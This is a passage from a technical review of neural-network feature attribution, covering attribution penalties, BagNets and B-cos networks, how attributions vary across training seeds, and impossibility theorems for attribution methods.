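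They relate this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For a standard network, an attribution map that avoids the background is some evidence that the network does not use the background. After training with a penalty on background attribution, the same map could mean either that the network has stopped using the background or that its output has only become flat at the training images. Researchers have even trained networks to produce misleading attributions while keeping their predictions the same.

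Tests that the penalty did not optimise give better evidence. The most useful ones measure accuracy after the cue is removed, randomised or reversed. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested their networks on the clothing alone and on the cue alone. A network that no longer relies on the cue should do well on the first test and no better than chance on the second. Occlusion can be another check if training used only gradients. All of these checks require the cue to be known, and the data used to choose λ must not contain it in its original form.

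When the cue is known and easy to separate from the object, it is usually better to change the training images than to penalise the attribution map. Attributions can still help decide which images to change. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), for instance, finds regions whose removal pushes the prediction towards another class, fills them in and trains the network on the altered images.

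## Networks designed to give exact attributions

The penalties in the previous section change the weights of an ordinary network. Another approach is to choose an architecture that computes each class score as a sum of contributions from parts of the input. The terms of that sum are the attribution, so no separate method has to estimate it.

### Averaging evidence from patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built such networks, called BagNets, by modifying ResNet-50. They replaced most of its 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, which do not combine neighbouring positions. Each position in the last feature map then depends on a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A linear layer turns the features a(p) of each patch p into class scores, and the logit is their average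 over all N patches:

y_c = (1/N) Σₚ w_c · a(p).

The average ignores where the patches are. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

BagNet-33, which uses 33-pixel patches, reached 87.6 per cent top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a few points below VGG-16. The gap is wider for top-1 accuracy, where Hesse and colleagues report 64.2 per cent for BagNet-33 and 76.1 for ResNet-50. BagNets are also slower because they shrink their feature maps less, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

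The patch scores show that BagNets often recognise a tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers in the photographs hold up their catch. A BagNet misclassified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because the cucumber slices in it had apple-like edges.

Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet maps to choose which patches to hide from other networks. Masking the 100 top-ranked 8×8-pixel patches lowered ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.29. Rankings computed on ResNet-50 itself lowered it less, to 0.38 with DeepLIFT and 0.49 with Integrated Gradients. This suggests that both networks use similar parts of the image. It does not show that a BagNet map explains ResNet-50, because a map of typical class content can do well on a deletion test whatever the tested network computes.

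### Scaling each response by its alignment

BagNets cannot use relations between distant parts of an image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, avoided this restriction by changing what each neuron computes. An ordinary weighted sum equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between weights and input. A B-cos unit fixes the length of the weights at 1 and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine:

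output = (w · x) × |cos θ|^(B−1).

With B = 1 the unit is linear. With B = 2, an input of length 1 at 0 degrees gives an output of 1. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half of what a linear unit would give.

For any particular input, the factor |cos θ|^(B−1) is just a number that rescales the weights. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix, and the product of these matrices over all layers is a single matrix W(x). The logit of class c is

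y_c = Σᵢ W_cᵢ(x) xᵢ,

and the terms of the sum are the contributions. One forward and one backward pass are enough to compute them.

The input contributions add up to the full output only if the network has no biases, so Böhle and colleagues left them out. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) showed in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* that biases accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits in a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary batch normalisation. B-cos networks also receive each colour value r together with 1 − r, because a black pixel would otherwise be zero in every channel and could never contribute.

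Training aligns the weights with the input because a unit's output cannot exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when the angle θ between them is zero. Binary cross-entropy falls as the logit for the correct class grows. Training cannot increase that logit by lengthening the weights, so it turns them towards patterns that recur in images of the class. A larger B strengthens this effect by further reducing the output for poorly aligned inputs. In a two-dimensional example, the best weights of a linear classifier depended on which other class it had to exclude, but with a large B they pointed towards the class's own examples in either case.

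### Accuracy, localisation and cost

The table compares ordinary and B-cos networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Localisation is the score in the grid pointing game. Chance is 11 per cent for the convolutional networks and 25 per cent for the transformers, which were tested on smaller grids.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary (per cent) | Accuracy, B-cos (per cent) | Localisation, Integrated Gradients on ordinary network | Localisation, B-cos contributions |
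|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 27 | 90 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 76.6 | 27 | 91 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 23 | 92 |
| Vision transformer, tiny | 70.3 | 60.0 | 40 | 70 |
| Vision transformer, base | 75.3 | 74.4 | 42 | 75 |
| Vision transformer, large, with four initial convolutions | 77.9 | 77.8 | 42 | 87 |

Accuracy fell only slightly, except in small transformers and in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design whose smallest version lost 5 points. The 2022 implementation took up to 60 per cent longer to train and run than ordinary networks of the same size.

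Integrated Gradients scored about 58 per cent on the B-cos ResNet-50, so roughly half of the 63-point gain came from changing the network and half from using its own contributions. Some of the gain from changing the network may be due to the new loss, binary cross-entropy, which can improve localisation by itself. Gairola and colleagues found that training the final layer with cross-entropy made even B-cos contributions localise less well. They also showed that B-cos backbones can learn from unlabelled images without losing accuracy or interpretability.

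For B-cos networks too, high localisation and correctness are different properties. B-cos maps sometimes included the surroundings for classes such as "gondola" and "golf cart". Böhle and colleagues expect this, since training does not restrict the network to using only the object.

### Converting pretrained networks

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks. An ordinary ReLU network can be written as a B-cos network that has B = 1, bias terms, and weight vectors of any length. The method sets B to 2 and the biases to zero, then trains the network further to recover its accuracy. For a ResNet-18, localisation was 21 per cent before conversion, 47 per cent when the converted network kept its biases and 88 per cent without them.

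On average over 12 architectures, converted networks were 2.5 points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch. They reached the same accuracy as those networks with about a fifth of the training, not counting the original training before conversion. The converted versions of the two largest transformers with initial convolutions never matched the accuracy of the versions trained from scratch.

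Five converted networks were more accurate than the ordinary networks they came from, perhaps because they had more training. But the accuracy of a ResNet-50 already trained with a better recipe fell from 80.9 to 77.3 per cent after conversion. As with adversarial training, the contributions explain the converted network, not the more accurate original.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP by training a copy to reproduce the original's image representations. Contributions to the similarity between a whole image and a caption were scattered, but giving more weight to positions that already resembled the caption made them well localised. Part of this improvement arose because the weighting changed the output being explained.

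The converted networks had weights of no fixed length, yet their maps were as well localised as those of the original B-cos design. A normalisation layer after a unit also cancels the effect of its weights' length. The limit on a unit's output therefore cannot be the whole reason for alignment. It probably matters more that units suppress poorly aligned inputs relative to well-aligned ones.

### Language models

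In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) extended the method to BERT and two related transformers pretrained on text. They removed the biases and the activation functions in the prediction head, set B to 1.5, and trained each network to adapt to its new architecture and learn its task at the same time. Accuracy fell by about 1 point on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews.

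The contributions were tested in two ways. The first test masks between 10 and 90 per cent of the text, starting with the top-ranked tokens, and records the average fall in the predicted class's probability. The second joins texts from different classes and measures the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct text. In the table, "best other method" is the highest score among methods such as LIME and sampled Shapley values.

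| Task | Test | Ordinary BERT, best other method | B-cos BERT, best other method | B-cos BERT, own contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | Fall in probability (points) | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| | Correct text (per cent) | 84.5 | 79.3 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | Fall in probability (points) | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| | Correct text (per cent) | 71.3 | 60.0 | 70.3 |
| Hate speech | Fall in probability (points) | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |
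| | Correct text (per cent) | 67.2 | 65.0 | 77.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful, although sampled Shapley values on ordinary BERT were slightly better at finding the correct film review. Falls in probability when words are removed are hard to compare between networks, because B-cos BERT may tolerate missing words less well. Comparing explanations within B-cos BERT gives better evidence, and its own contributions beat the best alternative there by 5 to 15 points on the same test.

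### What an exact sum leaves open

Attribution scores can add up to the output without explaining it. For any function f, the scores f(x) xᵢ²/‖x‖² add up to f(x), but their relative sizes depend only on the pixel values, not on f. The contributions in ReLU networks without biases also add up to the output, but they are usually noisy. B-cos contributions are more informative than scores based only on pixel values because they use the weights that the network applied to the input, and their high grid scores show that they depend on the class.

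However, the contributions in a B-cos network are calculated with the factor |cos θ|^(B−1) held constant, although it changes with the input. Take a unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and the input (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The cosine is 0.8, the output is 0.64 and the contributions are (0.64, 0). Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 0.8, because the input then points the same way as the weights. So x₂ lowers the output, but its contribution is zero. Gradient times input gives (0.87, −0.23), which also adds up to 0.64 but reflects the negative effect of x₂.

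The linear map is therefore unreliable even for nearby inputs. If x₂ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the map for the original input predicts no change, but the output falls to 0.60. B-cos transformers have the same problem with attention, because the map includes the attention weights but leaves out how the input affects them. Vision transformers also add a learned vector for each position to the patches. Part of the logit comes from these vectors, so the image's contributions alone do not add up to the logit.

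Attributions that add up exactly to the output can also be hard to interpret. Some B-cos networks learned to draw large positive contributions to every class from the edges of the image, and then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The attribution maps were accurate, but they highlighted the edges instead of the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes made the object visible again. Böhle and colleagues then changed the training targets for the wrong classes from 0 to one divided by the number of classes, so that training no longer rewarded large negative scores.

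BagNets give each patch an exact score, but an ordinary deep network computes that score from the pixels. If a patch with fingers and green water scores highly for "tench", the score does not show whether the shape of the fingers, their colour or the background was responsible. Brendel and Bethge inferred the cue by looking at many high-scoring patches, and this human judgement is not part of the exact attribution.

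### Whether deletion tests favour additive networks

BagNet-33 scored 0.80 in the single-deletion test, against 0.31 for the B-cos ResNet-50, but this lead may be partly due to the test itself. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one patch at a time relies on the simplifying assumption that features act independently. A BagNet nearly meets this assumption by design, because the effects of deletions more than one patch width apart add up.

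When features interact, a reasonable attribution can rank them in the opposite order to a test that deletes one feature at a time. For f = 4x₁x₂ + 3x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are (2, 2, 3), which add up to the output of 7. Deleting each feature in turn lowers the output by 4, 4 and 3. The feature with the highest Shapley value, x₃, therefore has the smallest deletion effect, and the rank correlation is −1.

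The gap between BagNet and B-cos supports the suspicion that the test favours additive models. Both designs give contributions that add up to the output, but a patch's contribution is independent of the rest of the image only in BagNets. Heavy reliance on single patches cannot explain BagNet's lead, because deleting the most damaging patch lowered BagNet-33's accuracy by only 13 points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50 and 38 for the B-cos network. The B-cos network's heavier reliance on single patches may, however, explain some of its small lead over ordinary ResNet-50.

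BagNet's high score still reflects a real advantage. In an additive network whose parts do not overlap, deletion, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all assign each part the same contribution, so the choice of method matters much less. But additivity restricts what the network can compute. For example, a label might depend on whether two distant symbols, each A or B, match. If the network adds a separate score for each symbol, its outputs for AA and BB must have the same total as its outputs for AB and BA. A BagNet whose patches are too small to contain both symbols therefore cannot score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones.

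## How explanations vary between training runs

Even an exact attribution explains only the network it comes from. Retraining the same architecture on the same data with a different seed usually produces a network with almost the same accuracy, but its attribution for the same photograph may be quite different. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well by some chosen standard. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on such sets and counts the seed among the arbitrary choices in development, because nobody knows its effect until training is over.

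### Retraining and resampling

Some attribution methods use random samples, so they can give different answers for the same network. For instance, software for Shapley values often fills in absent features from a background sample of about 100 rows of data. For a linear function, a feature's Shapley value is then its weight times the difference between its value and the background average. Suppose two independent features have weights of 1 and standard deviations of 0.3, and their exact scores for some input are 0.50 and 0.48. Averaging over 100 rows gives each score a standard error of 0.03, so about one run in three ranks the features in the wrong order.

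In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of retraining the model from that of resampling the background data by giving each its own random seed and changing one seed at a time. They tested five types of model, including neural networks, on four tabular datasets of 392 to 45,960 people. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than resampling did on the two small datasets, while resampling changed them more on the two large ones.

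How much explanations appeared to vary between runs depended heavily on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement between runs with a reference level obtained by randomly perturbing scores or rankings. Disagreement measured by the Euclidean distance between score vectors exceeded the reference for practically no pair of runs. When they used the overlap of the top three features instead, disagreement exceeded the reference in 24 to 49 per cent of comparisons for a transformer designed for tabular data, depending on the dataset. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, even the top-ranked feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons.

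Summarising the background by cluster centres made repeated runs agree much better, but it also changed what it means for a feature to be absent. On the credit data, the top three features in 78 to 90 per cent of the resulting explanations differed from those in the full-background version by more than the reference level. The sampling seed did not control every random choice in the software, so the background may not account for all the variation in sampling.

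*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) applies layer-wise relevance propagation to 200 transformer text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds. The study compares only models whose accuracy does not differ significantly, on texts that they all classify alike. Layer-wise relevance propagation is deterministic, so any disagreement between the explanations comes from the networks.

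### How far retrained networks agree

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette, with accuracies between 87.4 and 89.1 per cent. For each image they computed the mean map μ and the standard deviation σ of every pixel's score across the networks, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖.

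The ratio gives a rough estimate of how similar two networks' maps are. The expected dot product of two independent maps is ‖μ‖², and the expected squared length of each is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², so their cosine similarity is about SNR²/(1 + SNR²). The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Method | SNR | Approximate similarity of two maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
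| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Maps of pure noise would score about 0.18 on the first measure, because averaging over 30 networks does not cancel the noise completely. The figures for SHAP and LIME may also include random variation from those methods' own sampling. Grad-CAM has an advantage because its maps are coarse and contain no negative scores, so even unrelated maps overlap somewhat.

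Woerl and colleagues found that, in small convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, wider layers raised the ratio, extra depth lowered it, and adding ReLU or max pooling lowered it sharply. On Imagenette, a VGG-19 with SoftPlus scored 0.59, no better than the ResNet-18 with ReLU. This suggests that smoothing the activation function, which makes each network's map less grainy, is not enough to make different networks produce similar maps.

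Agreement also needs a baseline, because if income matters for every loan applicant, any two attributions will share it. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) therefore measured how similar input gradients were for the same input in different networks, and used different inputs in the same network as the baseline. They sampled the networks from 500 trained on each tabular dataset and 200 trained on each image dataset. The table gives similarity as the share of the top five features in common for tabular data and as SSIM for images.

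| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Colon tissue (images) | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The effect of the random seed on explanation maps varied widely between datasets. Maps for colon tissue hardly depended on the seed, but on Fashion-MNIST, one network's maps for two different garments were more alike than two networks' maps for the same garment.

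Black and colleagues also proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. The proof takes any bounded function with the desired gradient and, in each region where the original classifier gives one label, adds a constant large enough to give the function the right sign. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the function keeps the desired gradient except in a thin strip along the decision boundary. This construction preserves the labels but not the probabilities. If two networks gave the same probabilities everywhere, the gradients of their logit differences would also be equal.

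### Whether the initial weights leave a trace

Woerl and colleagues conclude that much of the information in a single gradient map comes from the initialisation rather than the data. Shah and colleagues seem to contradict this. To test whether the poor gradients of standard networks were left over from the random starting weights, they compared the gradient at every pixel before and after training on four image datasets. The two were uncorrelated, and the gradients were at least ten times larger after training, so Shah and colleagues concluded that initialisation plays little part.

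The two experiments measure different things. Shah and colleagues tested whether the initial gradient survives training, and Woerl and colleagues tested whether the final gradient depends on the run. A small network shows how the answers can differ. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the data and f has to return their common value. If training starts from u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 0), the initial input gradient is (0, 0). Only the first product can grow, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to u₂ and v₂ are both zero, and training ends with the gradient (1, 0). Starting from u = (0, 1) and v = (0, 0) also gives an initial gradient of (0, 0), but training ends with (0, 1). The initial gradient leaves no trace, yet the initial weights decide the attribution completely.

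When Woerl and colleagues gave all their ResNet-18 networks the same initial weights and varied only the rest of the training, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83. By the formula above, this raises the similarity of two maps from 0.33 to 0.41, so most of the disagreement remains. Their main experiment had given a ratio of 0.59 for the same architecture and dataset, which suggests that the size of this effect is also uncertain. Black and colleagues found that leaving out a single training example could change the maps. On German Credit, the rank correlation between gradients was 0.59 after leaving out one example and 0.25 after changing the seed.

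Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in initial weights, only in the order of the data, only in the units dropout switched off, or in all three. They trained small multilayer perceptrons on three tabular datasets and ResNet-20s on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept networks whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best in the pool. Where two networks predicted the same class, they compared attributions by measuring the overlap between the highest-ranked 5 to 25 per cent of features.

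On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the lowest overlap between explanations, about as low as changing every source of randomness at once. Changing only the data order or the dropout masks left more networks close to the best accuracy, and their explanations agreed better. A large Rashomon set (the set of networks close to the best accuracy) therefore does not imply conflicting explanations. On the images, the source of randomness made little difference.

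Apicella and colleagues cannot say why the results for images differed, because the image networks also had a different architecture. They suggest that chance agreement is more likely for images because the top 10 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. This explanation fails because two random rankings share, on average, 10 per cent of their top tenth, however many features there are.

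### Smoothing the gradient

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which can also bring the maps of different networks closer together. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proved upper bounds on two errors. One measures how strongly the map can depend on a single training example, and its bound shrinks as the noise level σ grows. The other is the distance between the smoothed and the original gradient, which is at most

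Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the network's weights. More smoothing thus allows more agreement between runs but also a greater departure from the gradient of the network itself.

Retraining for every replaced example would have taken too much computation, so the main experiment used two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. The noise had a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the pixel range. Overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 sets divided by the number in at least one of them.

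| Method | SSIM, original | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, original | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

For the input gradient, an overlap of 0.12 means the two networks share about 109 of their top 500 pixels, or about one in five, compared with 57 before smoothing. Grad-CAM maps are similar by SSIM, but their highest-scoring pixels mostly differ.

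Agreement between two networks' explanation maps is not enough to decide how much to smooth them. If the networks have opposite slopes at the same input, as on neighbouring pieces of the five-fold tent function, enough smoothing brings both slopes close to zero. The maps then agree, but neither shows how its network responds to changes near that input. Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for debugging a particular network and more for studying the phenomenon that produced the data.

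### The amount of training data

Networks might also agree better if they had more data. Choi and Farnia, in *On the Generalization of Gradient-Based Neural Network Interpretations*, argue that a reliable attribution requires more training examples than an accurate prediction. They measure an attribution's error as its distance from that of the best network of the same architecture, and bound how much larger this error is on new data than on the training data. Compared with a standard bound for classification, theirs contains an extra factor,

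Σᵢ Πⱼ≤ᵢ γⱼ‖Wⱼ‖,

where ‖Wⱼ‖ is the most that layer j's weights can stretch a vector and γⱼ limits the slope and curvature of its activation function. For five layers with ‖Wⱼ‖ = 2 and γⱼ = 1, the factor is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. But a larger upper bound does not prove that the error itself is larger, so the argument depends on the experiments.

Choi and Farnia trained networks on separate subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging in size from half of the training set to a sixteenth. As the subsets shrank, the rank correlation between two networks' attributions fell faster than the correlation between their predicted probabilities. This directly supports their claim, although networks trained on less data are presumably also less accurate.

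The other evidence is weaker. They altered images to disrupt one network's map, found little effect on a second network's map, and took this as a sign that the two networks had similar gradients. But an attack should transfer best between similar networks, so a small effect would suggest that their gradients differ. They also found almost perfect agreement between Grad-CAM maps after pretraining on ImageNet. More data may have helped, but if both networks started from the same pretrained weights, that could also explain the agreement.

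### Averaging over networks

The most reliable way to reduce the effect of the seed is to train several networks and average their maps. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks. It rises from 0.59 for one network to about 3.2 for 30, and two such 30-network averages would have a similarity of about 0.91. Black and colleagues found that ensembles roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on their main measures.

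Averaging the explanations of several networks can also give an exact explanation of their ensemble. The mean of the networks' input gradients is the gradient of their mean logit, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The same holds for Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values with a shared baseline or background. The averaged map therefore explains the predictions of an ensemble that uses the mean logit, but not those of a single member used alone.

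Black and colleagues' ensembles vote instead, and abstain unless a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level shows a preference for the leading class. An ensemble of five networks always abstains, since even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. With 20 networks, the ensembles abstained on less than 4 per cent of cases on six datasets and on 16.5 per cent on German Credit. In the tests, different ensembles of ten or more networks never gave conflicting labels. However, a vote changes only in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the averaged map describes the members' scores rather than the vote.

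Averaging attributions across networks can hide differences between them. If half the networks have the attribution (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for every network. Apicella and colleagues recommend also reporting the standard deviation, or how often each feature appears among the top-ranked ones.

### Wrong explanations or different networks

Any variation caused by the seed is noise to a researcher who wants to know which features of a tissue sample predict a disease, but it may be correct when the aim is to explain a deployed network's decision. Shah and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of an unstable model must itself be unstable. In the example with u and v, the two runs produce attributions of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are right. Woerl and colleagues likewise conclude only that differing maps must sometimes be incomplete as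 accounts of the data, not that they are wrong.

Explanations can also disagree between networks that rely on the same evidence. Majdandzic and colleagues' DNA networks all had the same planted motifs to find, but their maps varied widely in quality. The networks also differed in architecture and regularisation, so the result does not isolate the effect of the seed.

When two networks make the same prediction but have different attributions, a crossed deletion test can help show whether the networks rely on different features or the attribution method is faulty. The test deletes each network's top-ranked features from the inputs of both. Suppose network A returns x₁, network B returns x₂, and both inputs are 1. Deleting x₁ lowers A's output by 1 and B's by 0, while deleting x₂ does the reverse. Each network's output falls more when its own top-ranked feature is deleted, so the attributions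 reflect a real difference between the networks. Now suppose that both networks compute (x₁ + x₂)/2, but a faulty method gives attributions of (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Deleting either feature lowers both outputs by 0.5, so the test shows no difference between the networks to match the difference in their attributions.

Gradient maps could fail this test, since in deletion tests by Srinivas and Fleuret and by Brendel and Bethge, maps from another network did better than the tested network's own maps. Both comparisons used networks that differed in training or architecture, not networks that differed only in random seed.

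Occlusion provides some evidence that the differences between networks are real. Apicella and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with occlusion as with gradients. An occlusion score measures how much a network's output changes when part of the input is deleted, so two networks with different scores respond differently to the same deletion. However, they may differ only because the altered input is unlike the training data.

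The clearest way to test whether explanations reflect real differences between trained networks is to plant features in the data. An experimenter can plant two interchangeable cues and remove each in turn to find out which one a network uses. A faithful attribution should mark that cue, even if a network trained with another seed relies on the other.

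## What attributions fail to reveal even in well-trained networks

Planted cues show that an attribution can correctly mark the feature a network uses. But people usually also want to know what the network would output for other inputs, for example whether a higher income would have changed a loan decision, or whether a diagnosis would stay the same without the hospital's label on the scan. The scores for one input often cannot answer these questions, even if the network is accurate and the method has computed the scores correctly.

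### Equal scores and opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit of this kind. Their theorem has three premises:

- The method is complete (its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linearity means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.
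- The class of possible functions is rich. Within a distance δ of a feature's current value, the function can follow any pattern the user wants to test for, and outside that range it can continue in straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
- The question is how the output changes when the feature moves within δ of its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that range.

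Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Let s be the rule's lowest probability of being right among functions that rise, and t its lowest probability among functions that fall. By the theorem, s + t ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing does.

Two small functions show why. Let

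p(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ and q(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 4 ReLU(x₁ − 0.5) + x₂.

The functions p and q both rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients gives the attributions (1, 1) for both. But raising x₁ to 1.5 raises p to 2.5 and lowers q to 1.5.

In q, the part that depends on x₁ has a slope of 3 below 0.5 and −1 above it. If we keep the function fixed above 0.5 and change the lower slope to m, the score of x₁ becomes (m − 1)/2. Setting m = 1 gives a score of 0, and m = 5 gives 2. The same behaviour near the input is compatible with any score, because the score also depends on the function's value at the distant baseline. The general proof uses the same construction.

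The inequality concerns the worst functions in the class, so typical networks could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, then checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values were close to guessing in almost every test. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test changed single pixels, which is a harsher test than changing a whole object because one pixel barely affects the output.

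### Small changes and direct tests

For a small enough change, the input gradient does answer the question. At (1, 1), the slope with respect to x₁ is 1 for p and −1 for q, which correctly separates them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds at detecting sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, while complete and linear methods can still fail. How small the change must be depends on the function. For example,

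r(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 3 ReLU(x₁ − 1.1) + x₂

has the same gradient and the same Integrated Gradients scores as p at (1, 1), but raising x₁ to 1.5 lowers r from 2 to 1.3.

The theorem also does not apply to narrow classes of functions. For example, if a function is known to be linear, its scores determine its response to any change. The theorem does not apply to occlusion either, since occlusion is not complete, and it tests one larger change directly.

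Direct testing works for other questions too, but it can take many runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether an output with a slope of at most 1 is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in the pixels changes the output by more than 1 per cent. The test would detect such an effect with a probability above 90 per cent and give no false alarms.

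A different impossibility applies to correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. As with disagreements between seeds, this is because equally good networks can rely on different features.

### Whether regularisation narrows the class enough

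Regularisation makes some functions less likely, so it might exclude the ones that defeat attributions, but limiting the slope is not enough to do this. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if every function in the class has a limited slope.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a similar result for the input gradient. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the function's possible behaviour on a random sample of other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if only the function's slope is limited, because its gradient can change within a tiny neighbourhood of the input without changing its outputs at the sampled points. If the curvature is limited as well, a change in the gradient affects outputs further away, so gradients become informative.

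These results are proved, but they do not cover any particular training recipe. What they imply for trained networks is a matter of reasoning. Suppose the slope at the input is g and cannot change by more than β per unit of distance. If the feature increases by t, the output rises by at least

gt − ½βt².

With g = 1 and β = 2, raising the feature by 0.5 raises the output by at least 0.25. With β = 10, the formula guarantees a higher output only if the feature is raised by less than 0.2. The gradient can therefore support conclusions about larger feature changes when curvature is lower.

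Integrated Gradients needs a much stricter limit on the curvature β, because the average slope along its path can differ from the slope at the input by up to β times half the path's length. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with typical values around 0.5, the path from a black baseline is about 194 units long. The curvature would have to be about a hundred times smaller than a pixel's average slope to guarantee that the pixel's score has the same sign as its slope at the input.

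Ordinary training does not provide such limits, because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the kinks. SoftPlus, weight decay and a curvature penalty probably extend the range over which a gradient is useful, but they guarantee nothing about a change as large as removing an object. Günther and colleagues consider only tabular data and leave images to future work. Their definition of an informative explanation is also lenient, since an explanation qualifies even if it restricts the function only in a tiny region.

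### Cues that nobody suspects

An attribution could still be useful if it alerted people to an unwanted cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a cue (a hospital's text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. A network counted as reliant on the cue if adding it to images of other classes changed more than 85 per cent of the network's predictions to the cue's class. For the normal networks, the figure was below 10 per cent.

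Saliency maps were compared using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. For a network that relies on a cue, the ideal map marks only that cue. The table gives results for hand radiographs, where the cue is a tag on the image.

| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network, image with tag; ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
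| Normal network, image with tag; ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and normal networks, image without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

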